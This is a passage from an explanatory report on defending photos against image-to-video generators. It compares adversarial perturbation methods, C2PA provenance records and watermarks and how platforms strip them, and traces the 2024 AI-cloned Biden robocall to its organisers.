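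VGMShield does fairly well on transferability and deployment readiness because of its results on Gen-2 and Pika, though that evidence is limited to one example, a rocket. It does badly on adaptability because Pang and colleagues report no tests with compressed or resized copies.

### Why newer generators are harder to disrupt

Stable Video Diffusion is an older type of generator built around a U-Net, a network design taken from still-image models. CogVideoX, Open-Sora and Wan use a newer design, the transformer, which turns each patch of the compressed video into a token and passes information between tokens using a mechanism called attention.

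Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested protections on both kinds in *Anti-I2V*. Their own method changes a photo's colours but not its brightness, and alters its broad, slowly varying patterns. It aims to make the generator's deep layers, where recognisable content appears, behave like an early layer that carries almost none. It also pushes the generator to represent the photo more like an unrelated image.

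The figures below show face match and video quality for portraits, with a budget of 16/255. Face match is the similarity between the face in the video and the face in the photo, as scored by a recognition program (1 would be identical). An automatic scorer rated video quality. Lower scores on both are better for the creator.

| Protection made for | Tested on | Face match: none | VGMShield | Anti-I2V | Quality: none | VGMShield | Anti-I2V |
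|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamiCrafter (U-Net) | Same | 0.528 | 0.286 | 0.151 | 0.794 | 0.289 | 0.047 |
| CogVideoX | Same | 0.721 | 0.554 | 0.448 | 0.802 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Open-Sora | Same | 0.598 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.782 | 0.578 | 0.554 |
| CogVideoX | Wan 2.2 | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.439 | 0.899 | 0.624 | 0.623 |
| CogVideoX | Open-Sora | Not given | 0.566 | 0.467 | Not given | 0.632 | 0.588 |
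| CogVideoX | DynamiCrafter | Not given | 0.322 | 0.294 | Not given | 0.504 | 0.491 |

Anti-I2V cut the face match by 71% on the U-Net model, 38% on CogVideoX and 23% on Open-Sora when each test used the generator the protection was made for.

Vu and colleagues write that VGMShield works poorly beyond Stable Video Diffusion. The Wan 2.2 row supports this for faces, since VGMShield lowered the face match only from 0.672 to 0.628. But it reduced video quality as much as Anti-I2V did, so the modifier would get a poor video of a recognisable person. The tables leave out Stable Video Diffusion, so they don't show how much less effective VGMShield is on other models. On CogVideoX, VGMShield had the lowest face match of the older methods when the researchers made it for that model.

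*Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why Wan 2.1 resists protective perturbations. The first concerns its encoder, which receives the photo as the opening frame of a clip whose other frames are blank. A perturbation distorts the start of the compressed clip, but its effect fades quickly in the later parts. The gradient that the creator's program calculates fades in the same way, so the program mostly learns to spoil the opening frames.

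The second reason is that a text prompt that fits the photo can repair the damage, because the generator combines information from both at every step. Long and colleagues compared a protected run with an ordinary one at each step. When the perturbation targeted only the encoder, the two runs grew more alike as generation went on. But when they paired a photo of a swan with a mismatched prompt about a dragon, the protected run drifted away from the ordinary one, and the resulting video did not clearly resemble either animal.

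Immune2V uses both findings. It sets a target for every stretch of the compressed clip, so the later frames also shape the perturbation. It also makes the generator respond to the photo with a sensible prompt roughly as it would with a mismatched one. In a test with 50 pictures, it lowered the similarity between video and photo from 85.0 to 73.6.

That took a budget of 32/255, which lets a colour value of 120 range from 88 to 152. At 8/255, the similarity was 84.4, almost the same as with no protection. Long and colleagues also note that I2VGuard, a 2025 method designed to push the generator's output towards a black video, brought clear gains on Stable Video Diffusion but only marginal ones on CogVideoX.

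The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because DynamiCrafter, which Long and colleagues list among the models that combine photo and text in this way, was by far the easiest to disrupt in Vu and colleagues' tests. Transformers are also larger, and their attention carries details of the photo into later frames through many layers.

### Shrinking what later frames can read

Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *LETHE*, looked for the part of this process that determines how much of the photo ends up in the video. A transformer turns the photo into $N$ tokens, one for each patch. In every attention layer, each of these tokens gets a key, which describes what the patch depicts, and a value, which carries its appearance. Each token in a later frame gets a query, which describes the information needed there. The generator compares the query with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the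 values:

$$r_m = w_{m1} v_1 + \dots + w_{mN} v_N, \qquad w_{mi} = \frac{e^{s_{mi}}}{e^{s_{m1}} + \dots + e^{s_{mN}}}, \qquad s_{mi} = \frac{q_m \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_m$ is the query of later token $m$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of photo token $i$, and $d$ is the length of the key. The score $s_{mi}$ measures how well the query matches the key, $w_{mi}$ is the resulting weight, and $r_m$ is what token $m$ reads from the photo. In a portrait, a token that will become part of the face puts most of its weight on the face patches, and one that will become part of the wall puts most of its weight on the wall patches.

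The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result cannot fall outside the range of the values. If each value were a single number, say 10 for the face and 2 for the wall, later frames could read only numbers from 2 to 10. Real values are long lists of numbers, so each one is a point in a space with many dimensions. The possible readings fill the convex hull of those points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The attention weights determine where in the hull a reading falls.

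If the hull shrinks, the face and the wall become harder to tell apart, whatever the attention weights are. Li and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the readings can vary:

$$\frac{\|r_1 - \bar{r}\|^2 + \dots + \|r_M - \bar{r}\|^2}{M} \le R(V)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens in later frames, $\bar{r}$ is their average reading and $R(V)$ is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the values. The proof is short. Every reading lies inside the ball, so the average squared distance from its centre is at most $R(V)^2$. The average squared distance from the mean is never larger than the distance measured from any other point, including that centre.

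In the example with 10 and 2, the centre is 6 and the radius is 4, so the limit is 16. The readings reach this limit if half the tokens read 10 and half read 2.

This result covers a single attention operation, while a generator performs a great many, with other computations in between. To find out whether the size of the hull matters in practice, Li and colleagues went into the generator and moved every value towards the centre $c$:

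$$v_i \leftarrow c + \gamma\,(v_i - c)$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.8, a contraction of 20%, faces already had visible flaws. At 0.7, most of the video turned into blocks of colour with no recognisable subject. In the example, a $\gamma$ of 0.7 would move 10 and 2 only to 8.8 and 3.2, but it would cut the limit on variation by about half, from 16 to 7.84. Random changes of the same size did far less damage, so the contraction itself seems to ruin the video.

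A creator has no access to the values inside the modifier's generator. LETHE therefore searches for pixel changes that cause a similar contraction. Reducing $R(V)$ directly is awkward because only the outermost values affect it, so the program minimises a related quantity that involves all of them:

$$L_{\text{vc}} = \frac{\sum_i \|v_i - \bar{v}\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

with $\bar{v}$ the average value. The program adds this up over the chosen layers and averages it over generation steps. The fraction is the share of the values' total energy that the tokens do not have in common. For 10 and 2, it is 32/104, or about 0.31. If all the values were the same, it would be zero.

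Later frames also take information from one another, which could make up for a spoiled photo. LETHE's second objective increases the average match between the later frames' queries and the photo's keys:

$$L_{\text{aa}} = -\frac{\bar{q}^{\top}\bar{k}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This draws more attention to the photo just as its values become nearly uniform. The program minimises a weighted sum of the two objectives over 100 rounds. On portraits animated with Wan 2.1, the first objective alone lowered the face match from 0.817 to 0.590, and the two together lowered it to 0.428.

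Li and colleagues tested 350 portraits and 350 frames of people in action, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They made each protection for the generator it was tested against. The table includes Anti-Prompt, another 2026 method.

| Generator | Protection | Face match, portraits | Quality, portraits | Face match, actions | Quality, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | None | 0.817 | 0.946 | 0.758 | 0.838 |
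| Wan 2.1 | I2VGuard | 0.582 | 0.705 | 0.567 | 0.650 |
| Wan 2.1 | Anti-Prompt | 0.524 | 0.899 | 0.496 | 0.801 |
| Wan 2.1 | LETHE | 0.428 | 0.498 | 0.413 | 0.475 |
| CogVideoX | None | 0.661 | 0.912 | 0.574 | 0.820 |
| CogVideoX | I2VGuard | 0.492 | 0.775 | 0.454 | 0.653 |
| CogVideoX | Anti-Prompt | 0.342 | 0.777 | 0.352 | 0.765 |
| CogVideoX | LETHE | 0.297 | 0.495 | 0.252 | 0.483 |

LETHE had the lowest score in every column. Anti-Prompt had the second-lowest face-match score, so its videos resembled the person less, but their quality remained fairly high.

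These figures aren't comparable with those in the Anti-I2V table. Both groups tested an older protection, SDS+, on CogVideoX, with portraits from the same collection and the same budget, but it cut the face match by 38% in Li and colleagues' test and by 18% in Vu and colleagues'. A gap that large between two tests of the same method could easily hide the difference between two methods.

### A spoiled, frozen or different video

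The researchers disagree about what the modifier should get instead of a convincing fake. LETHE, Anti-I2V and Immune2V mainly aim for a video that looks broken. In *Vid-Freeze*, Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues (2025) object that a distorted video can still show a recognisable person doing what the prompt describes. They would rather the generator returned the photo without any movement.

Vid-Freeze pushes all the attention onto the first frame in the layers of Stable Video Diffusion that connect frames across time, so every later frame copies that frame. The researchers first tested the idea by overwriting the attention weights inside the generator, and the videos froze. The same target worked less well on CogVideoX, so for that model the method reduces the overall size of the attention weights.

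Vid-Freeze was very effective on both models, cutting the average movement between frames from 4.10 to 0.17 on Stable Video Diffusion and from 0.65 to 0.05 on CogVideoX. I2VGuard raised the movement on CogVideoX to 2.48, presumably because flickering distortions count as movement. Human raters scored protection on CogVideoX at 4.9 out of 5 for Vid-Freeze and 2.9 for I2VGuard. However, Chowdhury and colleagues had to build their own copy of I2VGuard because its developers had not released the code.

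In *I2V-DETACH*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) try to stop the video from resembling the photo, whether or not the video looks good. Their method changes attention in the opposite way to LETHE, weakening the link between the later frames and the photo and strengthening the links among the later frames. On CogVideoX, it reduced the share of attention that later frames gave to the photo from 8.7% to 1.5%.

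Twenty people rated how faithfully the videos reflected the original photos, from 1 to 5. I2V-DETACH scored 1.46 on CogVideoX, and the four other methods scored between 3.33 and 4.34. The videos often looked normal. They followed the prompt but showed someone or something other than the subject of the photo.

The best result depends on whom the protection is for. If the photo is a portrait, a good-looking video of a different person protects the depicted person well. With the snowy road, the modifier may still get a convincing crash on some other snowy road, much like one a text prompt alone could have produced, so the protection does little for the consumer. A frozen clip would protect the consumer better because it would deceive nobody.

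### The photo stays the same while generators change

The owner must choose a protection when she releases the photo. Zhang and colleagues stress that she can't recalculate it afterwards, while the modifier controls what happens to the file from then on. A photographer who used VGMShield in early 2024 would have protected her picture against Stable Video Diffusion, but a modifier who finds it in December 2026 can use a much newer generator. He can also try several generators and needs only one to work.

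Tests on models that weren't used to make the protection give some idea of how serious this problem is. Li and colleagues made LETHE perturbations on Wan 2.1 and tried them on four other generators. All the scores fell by roughly 40% on LightX2V and AccVideo, which share Wan 2.1's architecture. The face match fell by about 30% on Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video, which have different architectures. But those two are older than Wan 2.1, and the photo's owner needs protection against models that don't exist yet.

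Vu and colleagues made the Anti-I2V perturbation on CogVideoX and tested it on the newer Wan 2.2. This is the order that matters to a photo's owner, because a published photo may be altered with models newer than the one used to protect it. The perturbation cut the face match on Wan 2.2 by 35%, nearly as much as on CogVideoX, which is the most encouraging result for the owner.

Lee and colleagues found much weaker effects when they moved from CogVideoX to other models. They used a budget of 8/255 and a general measure of how much the video resembles the photo, on which 100 is a perfect match.

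| Tested on | No protection | Anti-I2V | I2V-DETACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX (the model used to make the protection) | 89.2 | 82.3 | 65.5 |
| Wan 2.1, 14-billion-parameter version | 92.4 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Luma Ray, a commercial service | 83.6 | 81.5 | 78.6 |

I2V-DETACH lowered the score by almost 24 points on CogVideoX but by only 5 on Luma Ray. The Wan and Luma tests used just 30 pictures. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Anti-I2V from details its developers gave them and used half the budget of the original tests, which may partly explain why it did worse here. Even so, a modifier might well use a service like Luma Ray, which the best protection in the comparison barely affected.

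Researchers have some reason to hope that protections will carry over to future models. Li and colleagues hypothesise that LETHE carries over because all the generators they tested use attention to gather information from the photo. Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that the underlying weakness has persisted through a decade of new designs. If they are right, researchers will be able to keep making new protections, but these won't help a photographer whose picture was published with an old one in 2024.

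### Cost, compression and older copies

Calculating a perturbation means running a large video generator many times and working backwards through it. I2V-DETACH takes about ten minutes per photo and uses 62 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics processor. A photographer with 200 photos from one assignment would need about 33 hours. Vu and colleagues managed with a 40-gigabyte processor, partly by using only the first four frames of each video. Even that is beyond most home computers, so most creators would have to send their unprotected photos to a company offering the service.

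Adding the same perturbation to every photo takes less computation than calculating a new one each time. Lee and colleagues trained one such perturbation on 250 pictures. On CogVideoX, it lowered a score for how well the video keeps the photo's subject from 97.3 to 93.3, while perturbations made separately for each photo lowered it to 86.4.

Once the photo is online, the distributor may compress it, which can remove fine detail, including part of the perturbation. The effect varies by method. Vid-Freeze kept working on CogVideoX down to a JPEG quality setting of 65%, but on Stable Video Diffusion it was reliable only down to 85%. Anti-I2V's face match rose only from 0.46 to 0.47. The basic version of I2V-DETACH lost more than a third of its effect, while a version that also alters the photo's frequency patterns lost much less. In all these tests, the researchers compressed the files themselves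 instead of uploading them to a real social network, which might also resize or sharpen them.

A modifier can also weaken a protection deliberately, and Zhang and colleagues think claims of protection most often fail against such attempts. The defenders reply that these attempts recover only part of what the modifier has lost. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attempts raised the face match under LETHE from 0.43 to about 0.56, well below the roughly 0.80 for unprotected photos.

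Lee and colleagues warn that the perturbation may also interfere with a video the creator has licensed, so she would need to keep a clean copy for the people she works with.

None of these methods protects copies that are already public. If the photographer posted her snowy-road picture last winter, she can replace the file on her own page, but anyone who saved the original can still animate it. Someone else may also have photographed the same road. A person who appears in photos often has even less control, because friends, employers and newspapers also publish pictures of her, and each would have to add the protection before posting.

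## Signed records and watermarks on the way to the viewer

Signed records and watermarks give the consumer something to check after a fake is made, but they don't stop a modifier from making one. They work only if they stay with the file until it reaches the consumer. Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested this with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that the file carried a provenance record with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted it to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, using the default settings.

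All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to find it. The note there read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

The record followed a standard called Content Credentials, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees. Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on the coalition's steering committee and together own four of the eight platforms.

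### How a record is made and checked

Suppose the photographer on the snowy road has a camera that supports the standard. When she takes the picture, the camera's software writes a list of statements about it, such as the time and the camera model. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls these statements assertions.

The software also runs the image data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same number. The software adds the number to the assertions as a "hard binding", which ties the record to that exact picture.

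Next, the software hashes each assertion, collects the results in a list called the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. Leaving out some details, this is

$$c = \big(H(a_1), H(a_2), \dots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad s = \text{Sign}(c,\, k)$$

where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the assertions, $H$ is the hash function, $c$ is the claim, $k$ is the secret key and $s$ is the signature. One signature protects everything. If someone changes the date, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they change the claim as well, the signature fails. The assertions, claim and signature together form the record, or manifest, which the software usually embeds in the file.

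A viewer's program hashes the picture and the assertions again, compares the results with the record, and tests the signature with the public key that matches the secret one. It must also identify the key's owner. For this, C2PA (2025) relies on the same kind of certificate that secures websites and signed PDFs. An authority on C2PA's approved list issues the certificate.

C2PA distinguishes three results. A record is well-formed if a program can read it, valid if the signature and hashes also match, and trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the list. Anyone could make their own certificate and produce a valid record with it, but the record would not be trusted.

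If the photographer crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program signs a new record and includes the old one as the record of an "ingredient". The viewer usually doesn't have the uncropped picture, so he can't recalculate its hash and has to rely on a note that the editing program checked it. If she crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the old hash stops matching. She can still sign the cropped version with a supporting program, and C2PA treats the new signer as vouching for the crop even though the record doesn't list it.

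An image-to-video service can sign its output too. In the best case, the crash video would carry a record identifying it as AI-generated and listing the road photo as an ingredient, which is almost everything a suspicious viewer would want to know. But the modifier can delete the record, and C2PA acknowledges that its standard does not protect against complete removal.

### What a valid signature proves

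A trusted record proves that nobody has changed the picture or the record since the signing, and that a particular key made the signature. Since version 2.0 of the specification, the key has belonged to a device or program, not a person. A photographer can choose to add her identity through an extension.

Whether the assertions were accurate in the first place depends on the machine that wrote them. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider a well-run data centre the safest place to sign. The owner of an ordinary PC can modify any program on it, including the one that writes the record. Phones are better protected than PCs, and the protection on cameras varies a lot.

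Two records can pass the same checks but deserve different amounts of trust. Version 2.3 of the specification lets certificates reflect how secure the signing device is. When the study came out, C2PA had not settled how platforms should show this to viewers.

### Where the record gets lost

Like taking a screenshot, editing a file in a program that doesn't support the standard can remove the record, or it can break the record's hash. Many platforms delete the record while processing an upload. Others read it but don't share the information, Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a news site that covers online deception.

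The Post tested one video per platform, so its test shows that a platform can lose a record but not how often platforms fail to warn people. Indicator counted labels in larger tests. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.

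The results were better in March 2026, when the site repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Many of the remaining failures came from mismatches between companies. IPTC maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, and its article *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. This was a clear change for LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had put no warning on the Post's Sora video in October. But Meta AI marked its pictures with IPTC's metadata and apparently not with Content Credentials. Instagram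 recognised some of those pictures, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

A label is also less useful than the record behind it. A viewer who sees "AI-generated" under the crash video can't find out who signed the record or which photo the video came from.

Some files have no record for a platform to read. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible logo. Platforms then depend largely on whoever posts the video to disclose that it is AI-generated, and that person may not want to. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes an unlabelled TikTok video in which a voice like Donald Trump's berated his Cabinet. More than 3 million people viewed it within days.

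### Using a watermark to find a lost record

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can remain after a platform deletes the record. It usually has room for very little information, but an identification number is enough, because the company that issues the record keeps a copy in a database under that number. If a newsroom receives the road photo without its record, it can read the number, look up the record and see what the photographer signed.

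C2PA calls this a soft binding. A soft binding can also use a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the picture's general appearance and compares with stored codes. Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture, but two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a record, a watermark and a fingerprint. They assumed that a secure online service had created and signed the file using all three. Only two routes led to high confidence:

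| What the checker finds | Confidence in the file's history |
|---|---|
| A valid record in the file, with a matching hash | High |
| No record in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored record with a matching hash | High |
| No record in the file, and a watermark that leads to a stored record with a different hash | Low |
| No record or readable watermark, but a matching fingerprint | Lowest |
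| None of these | None |

The second route, recovery with high confidence, works only when a platform deletes the record and leaves the rest of the file alone. The hash matches only if the picture data is exactly the same, and platforms commonly compress videos again after upload. The watermark may survive this, but the hash won't match, so the result drops to the third row even if nobody can see any difference.

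A journalist could still look at the stored record and compare the two versions by eye. Most viewers would see no result if public tools showed only high-confidence ones, an option Young and colleagues recommend considering. As a partial solution, they suggest that platforms add a new signed record when changing a file after upload.

### The creator's mark and the toolmaker's mark

The photographer can add a watermark to the road photo before posting it, and the toolmaker can add one to the video its service generates. If a decoder later finds the photographer's mark in the crash video, this is evidence that someone made the video from her photo. The toolmaker's mark points to the service that generated the video.

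A viewer who learns only that the crash video contains a photographer's watermark may wrongly conclude that she filmed the crash. A decoder should therefore report whose mark it has found. *SAiW* (Das, Adak and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed to do this. It hides a small logo in the picture, with different logos for different generators and for authentic content. The decoder recovers the logo and identifies the source.

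In the crash example, the toolmaker's mark enters the video after the photo has gone through the generator. This is a big advantage, because the mark only has to survive what happens to the finished video. *SIGMark* (2026) presents a mark of this kind, designed so that large platforms can read it with little computation. The paper reports very high accuracy in tests on 400 videos from HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.2, including some made from still images, even after disturbances to the picture and the sequence of frames.

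Toolmakers can also apply marks on a huge scale. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that more than 10 billion images carry Google's SynthID watermark. But consumers need a decoder to benefit from these marks. In October 2025, the Post reported that neither Google nor OpenAI offered the public a tool for reading its invisible marks. By August 2026, Indicator had found detectors for six of thirteen companies, and it fooled all but one of them.

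Visible marks need no decoder, but they are easy to remove. OpenAI put a logo on Sora videos, and according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), tutorials on removing it appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's release.

### Turning the photo into a video

For the creator's mark, the modifier's own work is the hardest test. Jia and colleagues offer a definition that helps to explain why. They call it durability:

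$$D(s \mid \sigma) = \Pr_{T \sim \Pi_T}\big[\,V_s(T(x)) = 1 \;\big|\; V_s(x) = 1\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the marked picture and $T$ is a change to it, such as compression. $\Pi_T$ describes how likely each change is on the picture's route to the viewer. $V_s$ equals 1 if a checker can read the signal $s$, and $\sigma$ stands for the checker's circumstances. Durability is the probability that a signal readable at the start is still readable at the end. A durability of 0.9 means the signal survives 90% of the changes it is likely to meet.

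The same watermark can be much more durable on one route than on another. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a watermark, VINE-R, and compared it with older ones. They set each decoder to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table shows how often each decoder found the mark, using averages that Jia and colleagues calculated from the paper's results.

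| Watermark | After regeneration | After editing the whole picture | After editing part of it | After conversion to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE-R | 99.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 36.3% |
| StegaStamp | 91.6% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 30.9% |
| SepMark | 67.5% | 74.1% | 95.0% | 8.8% |
| TrustMark | 21.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% | 39.6% |

In regeneration, a generative model rebuilds a picture so that it looks much the same as before. If this were the only thing that happened to the road photo, VINE-R's durability would be about 0.998, since its decoder reads almost every untouched copy. If 90 out of every 100 altered copies were regenerated and ten became videos, it would be

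$$0.9 \times 0.998 + 0.1 \times 0.363 \approx 0.93$$

That would be a good overall score for the watermark, but it would not reassure the photographer, who is worried about the ten videos, where durability is only 0.36. SepMark, the watermark designed for the Alice, Bob and Eve scenario, does even worse.

For the video figures, Lu and colleagues used Stable Video Diffusion, now an old generator, and looked for the mark in eight individual frames, skipping the first few because these closely resemble the photo. A checker with the whole video could try every frame and would probably find the mark in more than 36% of videos, though each extra frame adds another chance of a false alarm.

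VINE-R survives editing because its mark sits mostly in broad, slowly varying patterns, which editing models tend to preserve while redrawing the fine detail. Conversion to video weakened patterns of every size. Lu and colleagues attribute this to movement of the camera or the car, which also moves the parts of the picture that carry the mark.

*WaTeRFlow* (Jeong, In and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by including a fast video generator in the training process. It watermarks a picture, turns it into a short video, aligns each frame with the first, and trains the decoder to read the same message from every frame. On videos from a version of Stable Video Diffusion, the decoder read 84.96% of the watermark's bits correctly, compared with 73.92% for VINE. In the first frame it read 96.93%. Compressing the finished videos made almost no difference to either method, so converting the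 picture to video causes most of the damage.

These percentages aren't detection rates. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so guessing would get 50% of them right. The gain of 11 points matters a great deal if the watermark has to carry an identification number, because some of its 100 bits must go towards correcting errors. Information theory sets an upper limit on the number of useful bits that remain:

$$100 \times \big[\,1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)\,\big]$$

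where $e$ is the share of bits that the decoder gets wrong, assuming the errors are random. With 26% wrong, as for VINE, the limit is about 17 bits, enough to number 130,000 photos. With 15% wrong, it is about 39 bits, enough for some 550 billion. A practical system would get less from a single frame but could combine several frames.

Jeong and colleagues also got the best results of any method they tested on the newer CogVideoX. They expect accuracy to drop if a generator works very differently from the one used in training or changes the opening frame a lot.

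A protective perturbation is meant to cause that sort of change, so a creator may have trouble combining the two defences. WaTeRFlow keeps CLIP's summary of the marked photo close to its summary of the original, which helps the generator produce a faithful video. VGMShield pushes the same kind of summary as far away as it can. A photographer who uses both might get a spoiled video that no longer contains a readable mark.

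People can also remove watermarks deliberately. Young and colleagues cite research in which people removed nearly all traces of strong watermarks with little loss of quality, and they expect the most capable attackers to defeat records, watermarks and fingerprints. Attackers can forge watermarks too. Jia and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers could remove or imitate the marks of one family of image generators. A forged mark may be worse than a missing one because it can make a real picture look synthetic.

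### When a label reverses the truth

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Some of these attacks need no forgery. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dirt from a real photo of a road accident, and the tool signs an accurate record of the edit. If a platform reduces that record to the words "AI-generated", viewers may decide that the accident never happened. Someone who wants to discredit the photo could make such a trivial edit on purpose.

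As a remedy, Young and colleagues propose showing viewers more of the record, because a viewer who can see the original and the edited area can judge whether the change matters. They want platforms to preserve details of where the edits are and to let people download the full record.

The opposite reversal, in which a synthetic picture carries a trusted record from a camera, is harder for a viewer to notice. It requires a failure in the signing system, and a tool that shows only high-confidence results could still display the false claim as one of them. C2PA can reduce the risk by updating its list of trusted signers after incidents and by making sure that certificates reflect a device's actual security.

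A simpler problem is that anyone can change unsigned metadata, such as the date many cameras write into a photo's file. Changing the date can make a picture of last year's crash appear to show one from this morning. Young and colleagues want tools to separate unsigned metadata clearly from signed records.

Their main recommendation for toolmakers is to attach a signed record and a watermark that links back to it. They advise camera makers to protect the signing software with secure hardware. They would send weaker evidence, such as a fingerprint match, to forensic investigators, who are better able to interpret it.

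Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its study's focus on signed records is unsurprising. The argument for them is still strong, because neither a watermark nor a fingerprint can confirm that a file is an exact copy. The evidence for the study's recommendations on displaying provenance information is weaker. Its attack examples are worked scenarios, not experiments with viewers, and Young and colleagues call for research on how people understand the information.

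### Why a missing record proves nothing

All eight platforms in the Post's test removed the record from an AI video, and they would presumably have done the same to a signed news photo. Viewers on such a platform can't infer anything from a missing record, because every file lacks one.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point more generally:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{missing})}{P(\text{real} \mid \text{missing})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{real})}$$

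The last fraction is the weight of the evidence. If platforms strip all signed records and watermarks, it equals 1, and the viewer should not change his belief.

If platforms preserved every record, the implication of a missing one would depend on who signs. Suppose 60% of AI videos and 5% of real ones had a record. Then 40% of AI videos and 95% of real ones would lack one, so a missing record would be evidence that a video is real. If 90% of real videos had a record instead, only 10% would lack one, and a missing record would quadruple the odds that a video is AI-generated.

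These examples assume that people don't choose their tools with the record in mind, but a modifier who wants to deceive can choose a generator that signs nothing. If all deceptive videos and 95% of real ones lack a record, the fraction is about 1.05, so a missing record is almost no evidence of deception. The same reasoning applies to watermarks.

C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and warns against assuming anything from their absence. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more suspicious of unsigned footage as signed footage becomes common, and cite recordings of human rights abuses as a case where that suspicion could be badly misplaced.

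## The 2024 Biden robocall: tracing a cloned voice to the people behind it

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice without his involvement. The speaker urged them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

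People who answered the calls had no file to check for a provenance record or watermark. Investigators still identified the political consultant behind the calls, Steve Kramer, within two and a half weeks, apparently from telephone records. A separate analysis of the audio correctly identified the service that made the voice, but not who had used it.

### How Kramer arranged the calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, later reconstructed the weekend's events from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), on Friday he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to send a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew about AI. The acquaintance sent back two versions of the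 recording 76 minutes later.

The FCC doesn't name the acquaintance, but Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, has told reporters that he made the recording. He used ElevenLabs, an online service that can read any text aloud in an imitation of a person's voice. Kramer's father paid him $150 on Kramer's behalf. Carpenter showed NBC News how he had made the recording in less than 20 minutes and for $1, according to The Daily Beast's *Magician Says Dem Operative Hired Him to Make Fake Biden Robocall*.

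Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters. He chose the number that would appear on their phones. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls.

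The first confused recipient called Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m., and by around eight she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She reported the robocall to the state attorney general the next morning. His office, the New Hampshire Department of Justice, announced that day in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) that the voice appeared to be artificial. The White House confirmed that the message was fake, which it could do without a detector by asking whether Biden had recorded it. Voters therefore had a warning the day before the polls opened.

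### Several modifiers and no single creator

The creator in this case is hard to identify. Biden had been in public life for about half a century, and broadcasters, campaigns and the White House had published many recordings of him. The FCC's order does not specify which recordings were used to make the clone. Biden is the depicted person, but he could not have protected his voice in advance because so many clean recordings were already public.

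Carpenter, Kramer and Voice Broadcasting shared the modifier's role. Carpenter used the generative model. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's signature catchphrase. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a final sentence, in a different voice, giving Sullivan's number to anyone who wanted no more calls.

If the modifier is whoever operates the model, then Carpenter is the modifier, though he had little control over the harm. He said he had thought Kramer worked for Biden. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*. Kramer agreed that Carpenter hadn't known how the recording would be used. Kramer makes more sense as the main modifier, even though he may never have used the software.

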